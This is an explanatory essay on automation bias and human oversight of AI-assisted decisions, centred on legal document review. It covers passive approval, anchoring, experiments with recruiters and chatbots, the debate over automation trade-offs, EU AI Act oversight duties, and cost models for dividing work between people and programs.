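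Duncan and colleagues proposed this design but did not test it. They based it on the first author's seven years in intelligence and on interviews with two experts with 40 years' combined experience. It addresses a real problem, and an alert about later news might have helped the analyst who thought Cluster was dead.

But the alerts would still cover only what a program selects as important. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false alarms, and a searcher who receives too many may start to ignore them. Missed documents could do more harm, because a searcher who gets steady alerts may feel that she knows the whole collection when she knows only the parts the program flagged. Researchers could check for this by stopping searchers partway through, hiding their screens, and asking what the unopened documents contain and how sure they are.

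## Decisions that people approve but do not make

A reviewer who knows a collection well and distrusts the program that marks it can still approve every mark because she has 1,000 to get through by evening. Such decisions are passive, meaning that a person formally makes them but the evidence available to her, in this case the documents, does not influence them.

### A test for passive decisions

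A decision can be tested by asking whether the person would have decided differently if the machine's advice had been the same but the evidence had changed enough to justify another answer. If not, the decision was passive. For example, a program might correctly mark an email about lunch "not relevant". If the email had instead contained an engineer's admission that the product is faulty, and the program had still marked it "not relevant", a reviewer who was really deciding would have rejected the mark.

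A clerk who approves every recommendation and an expert who reads the email and agrees with the mark leave the same record. Only the clerk's decision is passive, because the expert would have noticed the admission.

It is less obvious whether a manager is making the decisions when she deliberately delegates a class of cases. Suppose she checks several hundred automated newsletters, finds that the program marked them all correctly, and tells the office to accept its marks on newsletters from now on. Her decision to delegate was active, because mistakes in the sample would have changed her mind. Each later decision is passive, because different text in that newsletter would not change it. This can be a good way to run a review, as long as nobody records that she examined each newsletter.

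Many decisions fall in between. A tired reader might still notice an outright admission but miss a hint that she would have caught if she had not seen the program's mark.

High agreement between people and a program doesn't show that the people are approving its decisions passively. If a program and a reviewer each mark 95% of documents correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 90.5% without seeing each other's marks (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Agreement means even less when relevant documents are rare. If each marks 1% of a collection as relevant, they will agree on at least 98% of it, even if they choose entirely different documents. Low agreement is also weak evidence that people are making their own decisions, since a clerk could reject every tenth mark to look diligent.

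When a person's own first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell whether she relied on it, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes those cases. A supervisor can learn more from planted documents like those used to train reviewers. If a reviewer approves the mark "not relevant" as often on relevant documents as on irrelevant ones, her decisions do not depend on the documents.

People can passively approve a program's decisions without overtrusting it. A clerk may doubt the program but have a quota to meet, or a junior lawyer may be sure that a mark is wrong but need a partner's permission to change it. Someone can also overtrust a program without being passive, by reading every document but giving the program's opinion too much weight in doubtful cases. The two problems need different remedies. Warning a clerk about the program's errors won't help if she already knows about them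 and has no time to correct them.

### Why people approve without deciding

Seeing a proposal first can pull people's judgment towards it, an effect called anchoring. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI tool's conclusions along with the X-ray, while others recorded a provisional diagnosis first. Those who saw the conclusions from the start agreed with the tool more often, whether it was right or wrong. The tool was more accurate than the radiologists, but they adopted enough of its mistakes that the extra agreement brought only marginal gains. Anchoring was minimal for critical or life-threatening findings, so the radiologists may have relied more on their own judgment when the stakes were high.

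*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how strongly pathology experts anchored on an AI's advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average was 0.51, and anchoring was stronger under time pressure. An average near 0.5 isn't necessarily a bias, because a person who averaged two equally reliable estimates would also end up halfway. The effect of time pressure may also be partly reasonable, since a hurried expert's own estimate deserves less weight.

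A machine's draft may also narrow what people look for. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that safety engineers who receive an AI-generated list of hazards will spend most of their time checking it, because checking has a clear end, unlike searching for missing hazards. An engineer who finds a missing hazard may doubt herself because the AI didn't list it. This is a theory, and Siddique's figure of 60 to 70% of effort spent on checking is an estimate. But the legal office faces a similar risk when staff read the 200 documents the program returned and not the other 9,800.

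People also approve passively when disagreeing takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they flagged. A review system creates the same incentive if clerks must justify every mark they reject but can accept a mark with one click.

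Some systems count silence as consent, so a person can approve something without noticing there was a choice. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), AI suggestions appeared automatically in the text people were writing, and some participants did not see keeping them as a decision. One said suggestions were "more like a default".

People sometimes have too little time to form a view. A reviewer with ten seconds for a document that takes a minute to read can accept or reject the mark, but she can't base either choice on the whole document. Software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) said that relaxed deadlines, together with a lecture and lab on working with AI, helped some of them take back judgments they had been leaving to it. This reliance on AI did not show up in the study's multiple-choice survey answers, only in the students' descriptions of their work in their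 own words.

### Experiments with recruiters and chatbots

In an early experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 CVs and judged whether the applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The right answers were based on the applicants' real test scores. Some recruiters worked alone, and the others had a tool whose accuracy they knew. The table covers the last 32 CVs, and its figure for each tool is the average for recruiters without a tool plus that tool's estimated effect.

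| Tool | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about 11 seconds less on each CV than those with the 75% tool, a clear difference. Their accuracy was one percentage point lower, which could easily be chance. They also did worse on a ten-point score that took their confidence into account, but this was only borderline significant. The experiment is good evidence that a better tool can reduce effort, but only weak evidence that it leads to worse decisions.

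Recruiters with the tool that was 85% accurate rejected about a quarter of its recommendations. They were right 74% of the time, compared with about 67% if they had chosen which ones to reject at random, so the CVs must have influenced at least some of their decisions. But Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that they would have reached 85% by following the tool every time. Collins also notes that recruiters read that one tool performed "very well" and the other "well", so the wording may have affected how hard they worked.

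Dell'Acqua explains the drop in effort with a mathematical model. In the model, a recruiter who makes an effort always finds the right answer, but she stops making that effort once the tool seems reliable enough. If she relies on a tool that is right 95% of the time, she gets 5% of the answers wrong, whereas a poorer tool would have led her to check and get them all right. In the experiment, though, recruiters without a tool were right only 72% of the time, so effort did not guarantee a right answer.

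In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from offloading, in which a person gives a tool a defined task, such as a sum to a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest. A clerk who approves marks she doubts is deciding passively, but she hasn't surrendered in this sense because she never adopts the marks as her own view.

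Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven problems in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to randomly give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others.

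In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half the problems, and when they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half its answers were wrong.

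The 80% figure overstates how much judgment people gave up. People without the chatbot got 54% of the problems wrong, so many of those who followed its tempting wrong answers would probably have given them anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, and means the chatbot's mistakes led people to miss about three in ten of the problems they would otherwise have got right. The experiment also changed the advice and left the problems the same, which is the reverse of the test for a passive decision. It shows that the advice changed people's answers, but some people may have thought about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing.

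In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy from 52% to 39% on problems where the chatbot was available. The limit did not increase reliance on the chatbot. People with the limit consulted it slightly less often than people with no limit, and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% against 75%). A time limit might increase reliance more in a document review, because asking a chatbot takes time, while a program's mark is already on the reviewer's screen.

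In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. Confidence labels did not produce this improvement in the experiments on overtrust. Shaw and Nave did not test payment and feedback separately, but payment for accuracy had no consistent effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, so feedback may have contributed more to the improvement.

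Advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this even when people had an incentive to be accurate. The questions were chosen so that the AI was almost always wrong, so the effect might differ with a reliable tool. In document review, the effect could be serious because reviewers often get a document to someone more senior by saying they are unsure.

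### Deciding first, giving reasons and judging separately

In the X-ray study, deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not lengthen the task. But the radiologists who decided first rarely changed their diagnoses when the AI disagreed, even though it was more accurate than they were. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which people's first answers differed from an AI's, and found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. Deciding first can therefore prevent passive approval but make people too reluctant to change their answers.

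*To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, compared three ways of making people think before they accept advice. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

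When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the three designs that made them think first. The first group named the right ingredient 8% of the time and the second group 27%. People with no AI got 49% of the same cases right, so every design left people worse off when the advice was wrong. Across all the meals, people with AI chose the best substitution about a third of the time, whether or not the design made them think first, compared with 17% for people without AI.

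Requiring written reasons has less evidence behind it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) credits Buçinca and colleagues with showing that making people consider why a suggestion might be wrong helps, but the designs they reported only delayed or hid the suggestion. The findings of Beck and colleagues suggest that if an office requires reasons, it should require them for accepting marks as well as for rejecting them. Otherwise, accepting takes less effort than rejecting. Even then, a clerk could paste the same phrase every time. Asking her to quote the sentence she based her decision on would at least make her open the document, though an irrelevant document may have no such sentence.

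Another approach is to keep human and machine judgments separate and combine them afterwards. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this independent aggregation in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI each judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

Berger and colleagues applied this rule to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. In all ten, the rule had higher recall than showing people the AI's advice and was more accurate, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. When the AI explained its advice, the rule was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. Those three all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, in which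 people were right only 51% of the time on their own.

People who received advice did worse overall because they deferred to the AI too little, which is surprising after the experiments on surrender. When the AI was right and disagreed with the first person, people with advice adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas a second person working independently agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with the first person, people with advice rejected its answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the second person. Independent aggregation therefore did worse when the AI was wrong, but it did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

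If everyone's mistakes are unrelated, the rule's accuracy is

*h* × *a* + *h*² × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

where *h* is the chance that a person is right and *a* the chance that the AI is. With an AI that is right 90% of the time and people who are right 80% of the time, the result is 92.8%, better than either alone. If the people are right only 70% of the time, it falls to 86.8%, and the office would do better to use the AI alone.

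Berger and colleagues combined judgments that people had already made, so nobody knew they were settling a dispute. In a real office, a second reader who receives only disputed documents might start to guess which side is usually right. The rule also can't catch a relevant document that the first reader and the program both miss, because nobody looks at it again.

Staff would need about 167 hours to read 10,000 documents at a minute each with the program's marks visible. The table estimates how much time each remedy would add to that.

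| Remedy | Extra time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Little or none | Fogliato and colleagues found no increase |
| Waiting 30 seconds for advice | Up to 83 hours | The delay in *To Trust or to Think* |
| Writing a reason | 83 hours | Assumes 30 seconds each |
| Second reader for disagreements | 33 to 82 hours | Berger and colleagues needed one in 20 to 49% of cases |

The extra time looks much greater to an office whose staff now approve the marks on each document in five seconds. It spends only about 14 hours on 10,000 documents, and any remedy that makes people read them all would add at least 150 hours. It would take less time to use these remedies on a sample, or on the kinds of document where mistakes do most harm, and to delegate the rest openly.

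### What a signature adds

Organisations often require a person to sign off on a machine's decision so that someone is accountable for it. This reasoning has some force, because a court can question a person and punish her for negligence, which it can't do to a program. Knowing this may make her more careful. Anyone harmed by the decision also has a named person to complain to.

A signature can shift blame without adding any judgment. A clerk who has ten seconds per document and no authority to reject a mark can't prevent the mistakes she answers for. The manager who set the quota and the company that sold the program may escape blame because she signed. Some Patriot missile operators who confirmed wrong targets similarly had only moments to question what the system showed them.

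Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a way to calculate the value of an approval. They multiply the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the average cost of that harm. An approval step mainly reduces the second factor, by stopping wrong outputs before anyone acts on them. Suppose a program wrongly selects 100 confidential documents for release, and each release would cost the company $5,000. A reviewer who catches 60 of them reduces the loss from $500,000 to $200,000. A passive reviewer leaves the loss at $500,000 and adds the cost of her wages. Srivastava and Sah rate decision authority at 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves and 1 if the system decides. A passive approval would be closer to 1, even if the official procedure gives a person the final approval.

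It therefore makes more sense to hold people accountable for decisions they can make. The manager who delegated the newsletters can answer for her choice of program, the sample she checked and the kinds of document she included. A clerk can answer for a mark if she had the time to read the document and the authority to change the mark.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also addresses automation bias by name, requiring that overseers can remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. For some systems that identify people from physical features such as their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some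 police and border work. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. The earlier date would apply to a tool like the one in Dell'Acqua's experiment.

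Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, since teaching students about it only partly reduced their errors in the flight experiments. The requirement for authority may matter more, because it addresses a cause of passive approval that training can't fix. But Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision and doesn't require anyone to test whether overseers would notice a wrong output. A company could provide training and an override button and still set a quota that leaves ten seconds for each case. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.

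## Do the benefits and costs of automation rise together?

An office that gives more of its reading to a program may expect to exchange one set of problems for another. Its staff have less to read, but they may overtrust the program, know less about the collection and approve marks without deciding anything. Many specialists in human factors think this exchange is unavoidable. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

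1. The more of a task a machine does, the better person and machine perform together while the machine works.
2. People pay less attention to whatever the machine is doing for them.
3. People who pay less attention know less about the situation, so they cope worse when the machine fails.
4. Therefore no division of work gives both the best routine performance and the best failure performance.

Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

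The conclusion is strongest if every increase in automation makes people cope worse with a failure. If an office could automate ranking its documents without making its staff worse at handling failures, the trade-off would begin only with further automation. The argument also assumes that nothing else, such as a good display, keeps people informed.

Even a real trade-off can be worth making. Suppose automatic marking saves an office 20 minutes on each day it works, but adds ten hours of work on a day it fails, because the staff have lost track of the collection. The office needs 30 good days to make up for one failure, so it saves time overall if the program fails less than once in 31 days.

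### Eighteen experiments pooled

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the versions within each experiment by degree of automation, giving manual work a 0 and the automated versions 1, 2 and so on. None of the experiments mixed stages and levels in a way that made the ranking ambiguous.

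They then ranked the results for each version, treating two versions as tied unless the difference was statistically significant, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched.

The measure they used, Kendall's tau, compares versions two at a time. With no ties, tau is the number of pairs in which the more automated version ranks higher minus the number in which it ranks lower, divided by the total number of pairs. An experiment with four versions has six pairs. If the more automated version ranks higher in five and lower in one, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A tau of 1 means that more automation always went with a higher rank, and −1 means that it always went with a lower one.

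The table gives the average tau for each measure. The *p*-value is the chance of getting an average at least this far in the predicted direction if automation made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Published *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after returning to manual work | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
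| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

Routine performance clearly improved with more automation, and people did worse when they had to take the task back. The drop in awareness is on the borderline of statistical significance, and the drop in workload is not significant. The published *p*-value for workload also seems too low, because the reported test statistic, −1.284 from 12 experiments, corresponds to a *p* of about 0.11.

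These tests looked for effects only in the predicted direction. That is defensible when a theory makes a clear prediction, but two of the 11 experiments on awareness found that it rose with automation. If the tests had allowed for effects in either direction, only the improvement in routine performance would have been significant.

The averages also don't measure the size of an effect. A one-second delay counts the same as a one-minute delay if both are significant. Because a non-significant difference counts as a tie, a small experiment can easily produce a tau of 0 even if automation had an effect.

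Another problem is that part of the apparent loss of awareness may be overtrust. The researchers counted errors of omission and commission as signs of lost awareness, along with direct tests of what people knew, but someone can know a situation well and still follow a machine's wrong advice. In a later talk at NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) described the awareness effect as weak and warned that the correlation did not prove that lost awareness caused the poor recovery.

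### The step from analysis to action

Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that the main danger comes when a machine goes beyond analysing information to choosing what to do. In a document review, this is the step from ranking documents to marking them. Psychologists have found that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. Someone who chooses each action may therefore keep a better grasp of the situation than someone who only receives the machine's choices.

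Six of the experiments compared automation on both sides of this boundary. Their average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for the return to manual work, a much steeper trade-off than in the full set. But only two of the six measured the return to manual work. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis, whose four authors looked for the boundary only after they had the main results. The boundary is a reasonable hypothesis, but −0.90 is a poor estimate of how much it matters.

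In the same talk, Wickens describes an experiment with a simulated robot arm that supports the idea more directly. One group of volunteers steered the arm by hand, a second steered by hand with a line on the screen showing the best path, and a third supervised an autopilot that followed the line. The guidance was correct for the first six trials. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning that should have sounded near obstacles also failed.

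The autopilot gave the best routine performance, but the people supervising it coped worst with the failure. The line alone also improved routine performance, and it did little harm when it was wrong. This suggests that an office could gain a good deal from ranking documents before it had to worry much about recovering from errors. But ranking errors may be harder to notice, because a clerk can't see a relevant document far down a ranked list the way a person steering an arm towards a table can see the table.

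Another experiment in the talk casts doubt on the claim that no arrangement can improve both routine performance and performance when the automation fails. Forty-eight people with experience of air traffic control used a program that advised them how to keep aircraft apart. After a period of perfect advice, the program recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft too close to a third one. Performance dropped at this first failure, but much less among the half of participants who had an extra display showing the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes. The display also slightly improved routine performance.

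In the experiments on overtrust, a fuller display did not help people reject wrong advice. The side view may have helped because it showed the aircraft themselves, so controllers could see the danger for themselves, whereas the displays in those experiments mainly showed how the program had reached its advice. In document review, an equivalent display would show the clerk the email's text and the messages around it, along with the program's mark. Wickens acknowledges that the full experiment remains to be done, since this one did not test what happens when a less automated aid fails.

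### The dispute over nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They argue that the results may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours but not for complex professional work.

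The published figures partly support this objection. The average tau for routine performance is about 0.05 in the four experiments without students and about 0.66 in the other 12 that measured it. Only one of the four, with 20 air traffic controllers, measured the return to manual work, and it found no significant effect. But four experiments are too few to show that professionals are different, especially when one had only six participants and another had only three in each group.

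Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own test of the trade-off in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews carried out procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator at four degrees of automation, the lowest being manual work. During a test of the plant's pressure relief system, one valve stuck open, and the crew had to notice this and close another valve to block the leak. The stuck valve caused trouble again later, when the researchers introduced other faults and the reactor shut down automatically.

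The degree of automation had no significant effect on the crews' workload or on how well they dealt with the stuck valve. Their situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the trade-off model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

The following year, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important is that a valve failed, while the program guiding the crew kept working. A more automated program might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the program itself disappears or gives bad instructions.

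Endsley largely supported the reply when she joined the debate in 2024, but she disagreed on this point and thought the stuck valve was typical of many real automation failures. The valve stopped the automated procedure because the conditions for the next step were not met, so the crews had to deal with a program that could not continue. But the program never misled them. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about how crews cope with an interruption, but very little about overtrust.

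Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario, the crew may have worked out what they had not understood during it. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that stopping a realistic simulation to ask questions disrupts the work, and that no measure of awareness has been properly validated for industrial plants. That is a fair defence of their choice, but the ratings are still not evidence that the crews knew the state of the plant as the fault developed.

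The third objection was that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning answered by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. Again they found no significant effect of automation on response time or task performance (*p* = 0.78 and 0.70). This makes a large effect less likely, but a small one is still possible.

The crews' own ratings supported the trade-off. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) found that operators reported significantly more trouble with being out of the loop, and with cooperating with the program, as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning warned that the operators may have been unfamiliar with the program or disliked it. The ratings show that experienced operators saw a risk, but their performance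 in this experiment did not confirm it.

Finally, the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether benefits and costs rose together. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a related experiment that did measure it, in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no significant effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. An office would want the same result but may not get it, because the participants, mostly engineers, worked alone and could choose not to use the program.

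Endsley also pointed to a published list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. She judged that 58% involved crews who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. These cases show that professionals can lose track of an automated system, with terrible results. But we can't tell from them whether the risk rises with the degree of automation, because the list leaves out flights on which nothing went wrong and doesn't compare more and less automated aircraft.

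Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that the evidence for a trade-off among professionals is thin, and that designers should not treat the 2014 averages as predictions for a power plant or an office. Wickens and colleagues have shown that the nuclear experiment did not test the most important case, in which a program gives wrong instructions. Neither side has shown how increasing automation affects experts when the instructions are wrong. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning remained sceptical of the trade-off, while Wickens and colleagues called the question open, which this evidence supports.

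### Two degrees of automation at once

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) returned to air traffic control in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. People watched simulated air traffic with a program that helped them detect aircraft on course to come too close together. When the program failed to deal with such a conflict, people using the less automated version resolved it faster than those using the more automated one. This fits the argument, though the evidence again comes from a simulation.

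Most of these experiments gave each person one degree of automation at a time, but real tools often combine several. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) studied people using a lower and a higher degree together in simulated air traffic control. It concluded that having both could help people when the higher degree fails and the lower one stays reliable, but could make things worse if both fail.

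A document review could combine a ranking with automatic marks in the same way. Suppose a program marks an email "not relevant" but the ranking puts it 30th out of 10,000. The mismatch gives the clerk a reason to open it. If the mark is wrong and the ranking also puts the email near the bottom, the clerk may be more confident in the wrong answer than she would have been with the mark alone.

The second tool therefore helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Many programs produce marks by setting a cutoff in their own ranking and rejecting everything below it. Such a ranking can never contradict the marks, so it offers no protection. The robot arm had the same weakness, because the autopilot followed the orange line and one set of wrong coordinates misdirected both. A second tool that works differently, such as a keyword search for the names of the people in the dispute, would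 protect an office better, even if it were less accurate overall.

### Does overload fall as automation rises?

The idea of a trade-off between overload and overtrust also depends on more automation leaving people with less to do. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that automation improves routine performance. In the 2014 meta-analysis, 12 experiments measured self-reported workload. As automation increased, workload fell in six of them, rose in two and did not change significantly in four.

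Eight experiments measured workload less directly, by how well people did on a second task while the automation was working. If automation frees some of a person's capacity, they should do better on the second task. People did better with more automation in three of the experiments, and the degree of automation made no significant difference in the other five. On average, performance on the second task improved with the degree of automation, and the effect was statistically significant (tau = 0.291, *p* = 0.042). The nuclear crews and the drivers of partly automated cars, whose results other researchers had pooled, showed no clear overall reduction in workload.

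Automation can still prevent overload by shortening the work, even if it makes none of the work easier. A clerk who reads 200 documents chosen by a program may find each minute as demanding as if she were reading all 10,000, but she finishes in less than half a day. Most of the experiments could not detect this benefit because they measured how demanding a task felt, or how much spare capacity people had, during a session of fixed length.

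Automation can also create overload, as it does for security analysts who receive thousands of automated alerts a day. And when a tool saves time, managers can fill that time with more work. Suppose a clerk reads 480 documents in an eight-hour day, at a minute each. If a program marks the documents first and she only checks its marks, she needs 20 seconds for each and can get through 1,440. If her manager then sets a quota of 3,000, she is overloaded, with less than ten seconds for each document.

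### When the costs add up

A program that marks documents can hide a clerk's overload. Without the program, the clerk with a quota of 3,000 would read 480 documents and leave 2,520 visibly unfinished. With it, she can check 1,440 properly and approve the program's decisions on the other 1,560 without reading them. She is still overloaded, but the record shows 3,000 completed decisions. If 2% of the program's marks are wrong, about 31 mistakes go through among the documents she didn't read.

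Some of this is sensible, because the busier she is, the harder it is to spare time to check any one mark. It becomes overtrust if she approves everything late in the day, including kinds of document the program often gets wrong.

When she is busy, she checks fewer marks and so sees fewer of the program's mistakes, which can also raise her opinion of it. She may then keep checking less after the rush is over.

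Experiments support part of this account. In the 1993 cockpit simulation, when people relying on a steady automatic system also had other tasks, they caught far fewer of the faults it missed. Pathology experts gave more weight to an AI's advice under time pressure. But a 30-second limit did not make people follow a chatbot's wrong answers more often, and the 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that the trade-off depended on how many tasks people had. Only four of its 18 experiments used a single task, so it could easily have missed a difference.

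Endsley offers an explanation for some of the conflicting results on awareness. When a machine takes over a task, people may at first use their freed attention to learn more about the situation, but this benefit disappears once other tasks compete for that attention. On this account, the same program could improve a clerk's knowledge of a collection in a quiet week and reduce it in a busy one.

An office that automates to cope with overload is usually in the second position. It brings in the program when its staff have the least time to check the results. If it then fills the time saved with more documents, it takes on the drawbacks of automation without relieving the overload. It can avoid some of this by keeping part of the saved time for checking. For example, a quota of 1,200 would more than double the clerk's original output and still leave her 24 seconds for each document.

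## How the best division changes with the task

Setting aside time for checking is worthwhile only if checking improves the results, which depends on the task. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a simple rule for choosing between a person and a machine. The rule is to multiply the probability of each kind of error by the loss it causes, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the lowest total. They were writing about detecting failures, so the errors are misses and false alarms, and the calculation must also include the probability that a failure has occurred. In a document review, the total should also include the cost of the work.

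The legal office has 10,000 documents, of which 100 are relevant. Suppose the program costs $500 to set up, a clerk costs $30 an hour, and each irrelevant document sent to the other side costs $10. Suppose also that clerks miss 10% of the relevant documents they read and wrongly keep 1% of the irrelevant ones.

| Option | Misses | False alarms | Cost of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read everything | 10 | 99 | $5,000 |
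| Program alone | 20 | 120 | $500 |
| Program, then staff check its 200 results | 28 | About 1 | $600 |

The best choice depends on the cost of missing a relevant document. If a miss costs less than about $136, the office should have its staff check the program's results. Between $136 and $429, it should use the program alone, because staff who check only the results can't find anything the program missed but will throw out some of what it found. Above $429, the staff should read every document.

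The best division also depends on how common relevant documents are. If 1,000 of the documents were relevant and all the error rates stayed the same, reading everything would be cheaper than using the program alone once a miss cost more than about $43, because the same hours of reading would prevent ten times as many misses.

The rule's choice is only as reliable as its estimates, and the office may have little idea how many documents its program misses. It can still work out how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the choice. The rule also treats one loss of $1 million the same as a thousand losses of $1,000, though a small company might find the single large loss harder to survive. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value.

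### When checking adds errors

A simple model shows when a person who checks a machine reduces its errors. Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors the checker corrects, and *w* the share of correct cases she spoils by changing them. The share of errors after checking is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*

This is lower than *e* only if

*w* < *e* × *c* / (1 − *e*)

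Suppose a program marks 5% of 10,000 documents wrongly and a clerk corrects 40% of those 500 mistakes, leaving 300. If she also wrongly changes 3% of the 9,500 correct marks, she adds 285 mistakes, and the error rate rises to 5.85%. If she wrongly changes only 1%, she adds 95, and the rate falls to 3.95%.

Now suppose the office buys a program that is wrong only 1% of the time, and the clerk still corrects 40% of its mistakes and spoils 1% of its correct marks. In 10,000 marks, she leaves 60 of the program's 100 mistakes and adds 99 of her own, so the error rate rises to 1.59%. The office is still better off with the new program, but it would make fewer errors without her checks. Her checks now do more harm than good if she spoils more than 0.4% of correct marks, compared with 2.1% under the old program.

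These figures are invented, but people do sometimes make a good machine's results worse. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes an experiment on detecting lies in which one model was right 90% of the time, while people who saw its predictions were right only 76% of the time. They must have overturned about 16% of the model's correct judgments, or more if they also corrected some of its mistakes.

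Students choosing between uncrewed vehicles in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues did better. Without confidence labels, they accepted 88% of the program's correct advice and rejected 73% of its wrong advice, so *w* was 12% and *c* was 73%. The program was wrong a quarter of the time, so the limit for *w* was about 24%. Their checking cut the errors from 25% to about 16%. It helped even though they spoiled a fair number of correct answers, because they had far more mistakes to catch than the people judging lies.

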